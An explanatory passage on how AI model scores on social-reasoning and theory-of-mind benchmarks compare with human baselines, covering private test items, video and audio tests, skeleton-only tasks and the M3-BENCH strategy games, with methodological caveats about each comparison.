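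The best protection is to write more items than the benchmark needs, test people on all of them at once and keep some private. If a new model scores eight points above people on the public items but only one point above them on the private ones, exposure probably explains most of its lead. Researchers can also test a fresh sample from the same population every few years and print the date of the human data beside the model's release date.

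Even private items don't stay unseen forever, because researchers have to send them to a company's servers to test its models. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, lists a model on its leaderboards only if the organization behind it is encountering the prompts for the first time. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking private items for bad answer keys like those that Ying and colleagues found. An independent group could inspect the items under a confidentiality agreement.

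### Pictures, sound and video

A written scenario states facts that people would otherwise have to infer from behavior. The secret-loan item states that the friend wants the loan kept from the daughter. In real life, the daughter might have to notice that her father turns his phone over when she enters the room. A model that does well on written scenarios could therefore do worse when working from camera footage, and recent results suggest that the difference is large.

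In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, from Scale AI and the company Elorian, the test-taker answers 522 questions about pictures and silent videos in their own words. One question asks why a person in a video stops running after a bus. Each answer has to meet every point on a checklist, and Claude Opus 5 does the marking. The social questions cover intentions, beliefs, roles and norms. Twenty annotators provided the human baseline, and these are some of the results:

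| | All questions | Social questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1% | 89.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6% | 40.0% |

In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 55.4 per cent on Scale Labs' leaderboard, slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

The human score is high partly because of how Guo and colleagues chose the questions. They kept a question only if three rounds of reviewers all approved it, and dropped questions that people interpreted differently. Only 522 of the 3,466 original questions remained. The 93.1 per cent is therefore people's score on questions whose answers they agree on, and they would presumably have scored lower on the rejected ones. The researchers also describe their pool of annotators as demographically narrow, and treat the theory-of-mind scores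 as agreement with those annotators.

The gap doesn't show that models are bad at social reasoning either. When Guo and colleagues classified the models' mistakes on the theory-of-mind questions, they attributed 39 per cent to missing a decisive visual cue, 22 per cent to misidentifying a person, role or object, and only 23 per cent to misjudging someone's intention. A model that doesn't see the man turn his phone over can't reason about why he did it. Researchers could separate vision from social reasoning by describing the cue to the models in writing and asking the same question. If the models then answered correctly, the problem would be their vision.

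GPT-6 Astra's score also rose by 17.9 points when the researchers gave it 500 frames per video instead of 10. But none of these changes came close to closing the gap. Even with tools, the best result on the 388-question subset was 59.3 per cent.

On other videos, the gap is much smaller. *Perception First* reports 81.2 per cent accuracy for its system on the ImplicitQA test, compared with 83.0 for non-experts. On a second measure, the system was further behind, at 78.9 against 85.6. Someone may therefore conclude that models are far behind people at understanding video, or that they have nearly caught up, depending on which of these tests they have read about.

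People and models can also reach the same score using different information. In *FriendBench* (2026), the test-taker judges whether two people in a recording are friends or strangers. The best models were as accurate as the human crowd, but their top accuracy was 66.7 per cent with sound alone and did not rise when video was added. People did better when they could also see the pair. This difference showed up because each channel was tested separately, and a single accuracy figure for the full recordings would not have shown it. The models also chose "stranger" too often, while people's answers were balanced.

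Researchers can also restrict people to the input the model receives. In *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (2026), people and models predicted whether someone was about to interact with a robot. Some saw only a moving skeleton, the outline of joints and limbs that a simple tracking program extracts from a video. With the skeleton alone, people reached an average F1 of 0.57. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms.) People did better than every model trained on skeletons, so those models had failed to use information the skeletons contained.

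Annotators agreed less when they could see the person (an average correlation of 0.26) than when they saw the skeletons (0.42). People form different impressions of someone's appearance, so a baseline from full video may need more people per item than one from a reduced version.

### Games and actions

In interactive tests, people and models can face different conditions even under the same rules. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and 50 crowdworkers on 24 games in which the players' interests partly conflict. The games range from a single choice between cooperating with a partner and betraying them to hidden-role games with lying and persuasion. The crowdworkers used the same interface and payoff rules as the models.

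The researchers give separate scores for what a player does, the reasons the player states and what the player says to others. These are the averages out of 100 on the hardest of four levels:

| | Actions and outcomes | Stated reasons | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |

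The first column alone doesn't show that GPT-5 pro communicated much worse than people. Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in other models built for long reasoning.

They also conclude that people are markedly more consistent across the three scores than models. People's average scores differ by about seven points. GPT-5 pro's differ by 25, which supports the conclusion, but those of the two strongest models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, differ by only two or three. The researchers calculated consistency separately for each game, and averages can hide contradictions within a game, so their conclusion may still be right, but it needs support from the per-game results.

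The second column is the hardest to compare. Typing out reasons takes people much more effort than it takes a model, so people may have left out considerations that they did take into account. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models in the test, scored the reasons, though Xie and colleagues report that their main conclusions held up when they changed the judge. Each person also played all 24 games twice, once in silence and once with conversation, and could learn or tire along the way, while the models played independent episodes. Researchers could measure these effects by varying the order of the games and comparing people's early games with their late ones.

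The room-moving tasks of Slater and colleagues involve no conversation. GPT-5 completed about 80 per cent of them and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants. An AI agent that works in an office or a household also influences what people believe by what it moves, hides or leaves in view, and a test of stories and questions can't measure that.

The human baseline in this experiment covers only the actions, so it is unclear whether people would also do worse on the actions than on the questions, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 does. They might, since knowing what Sally believes is easier than planning a series of moves to make her believe it. Giving half the participants the questions and the other half the actions would show whether the drop is a weakness of the model or a property of the task.
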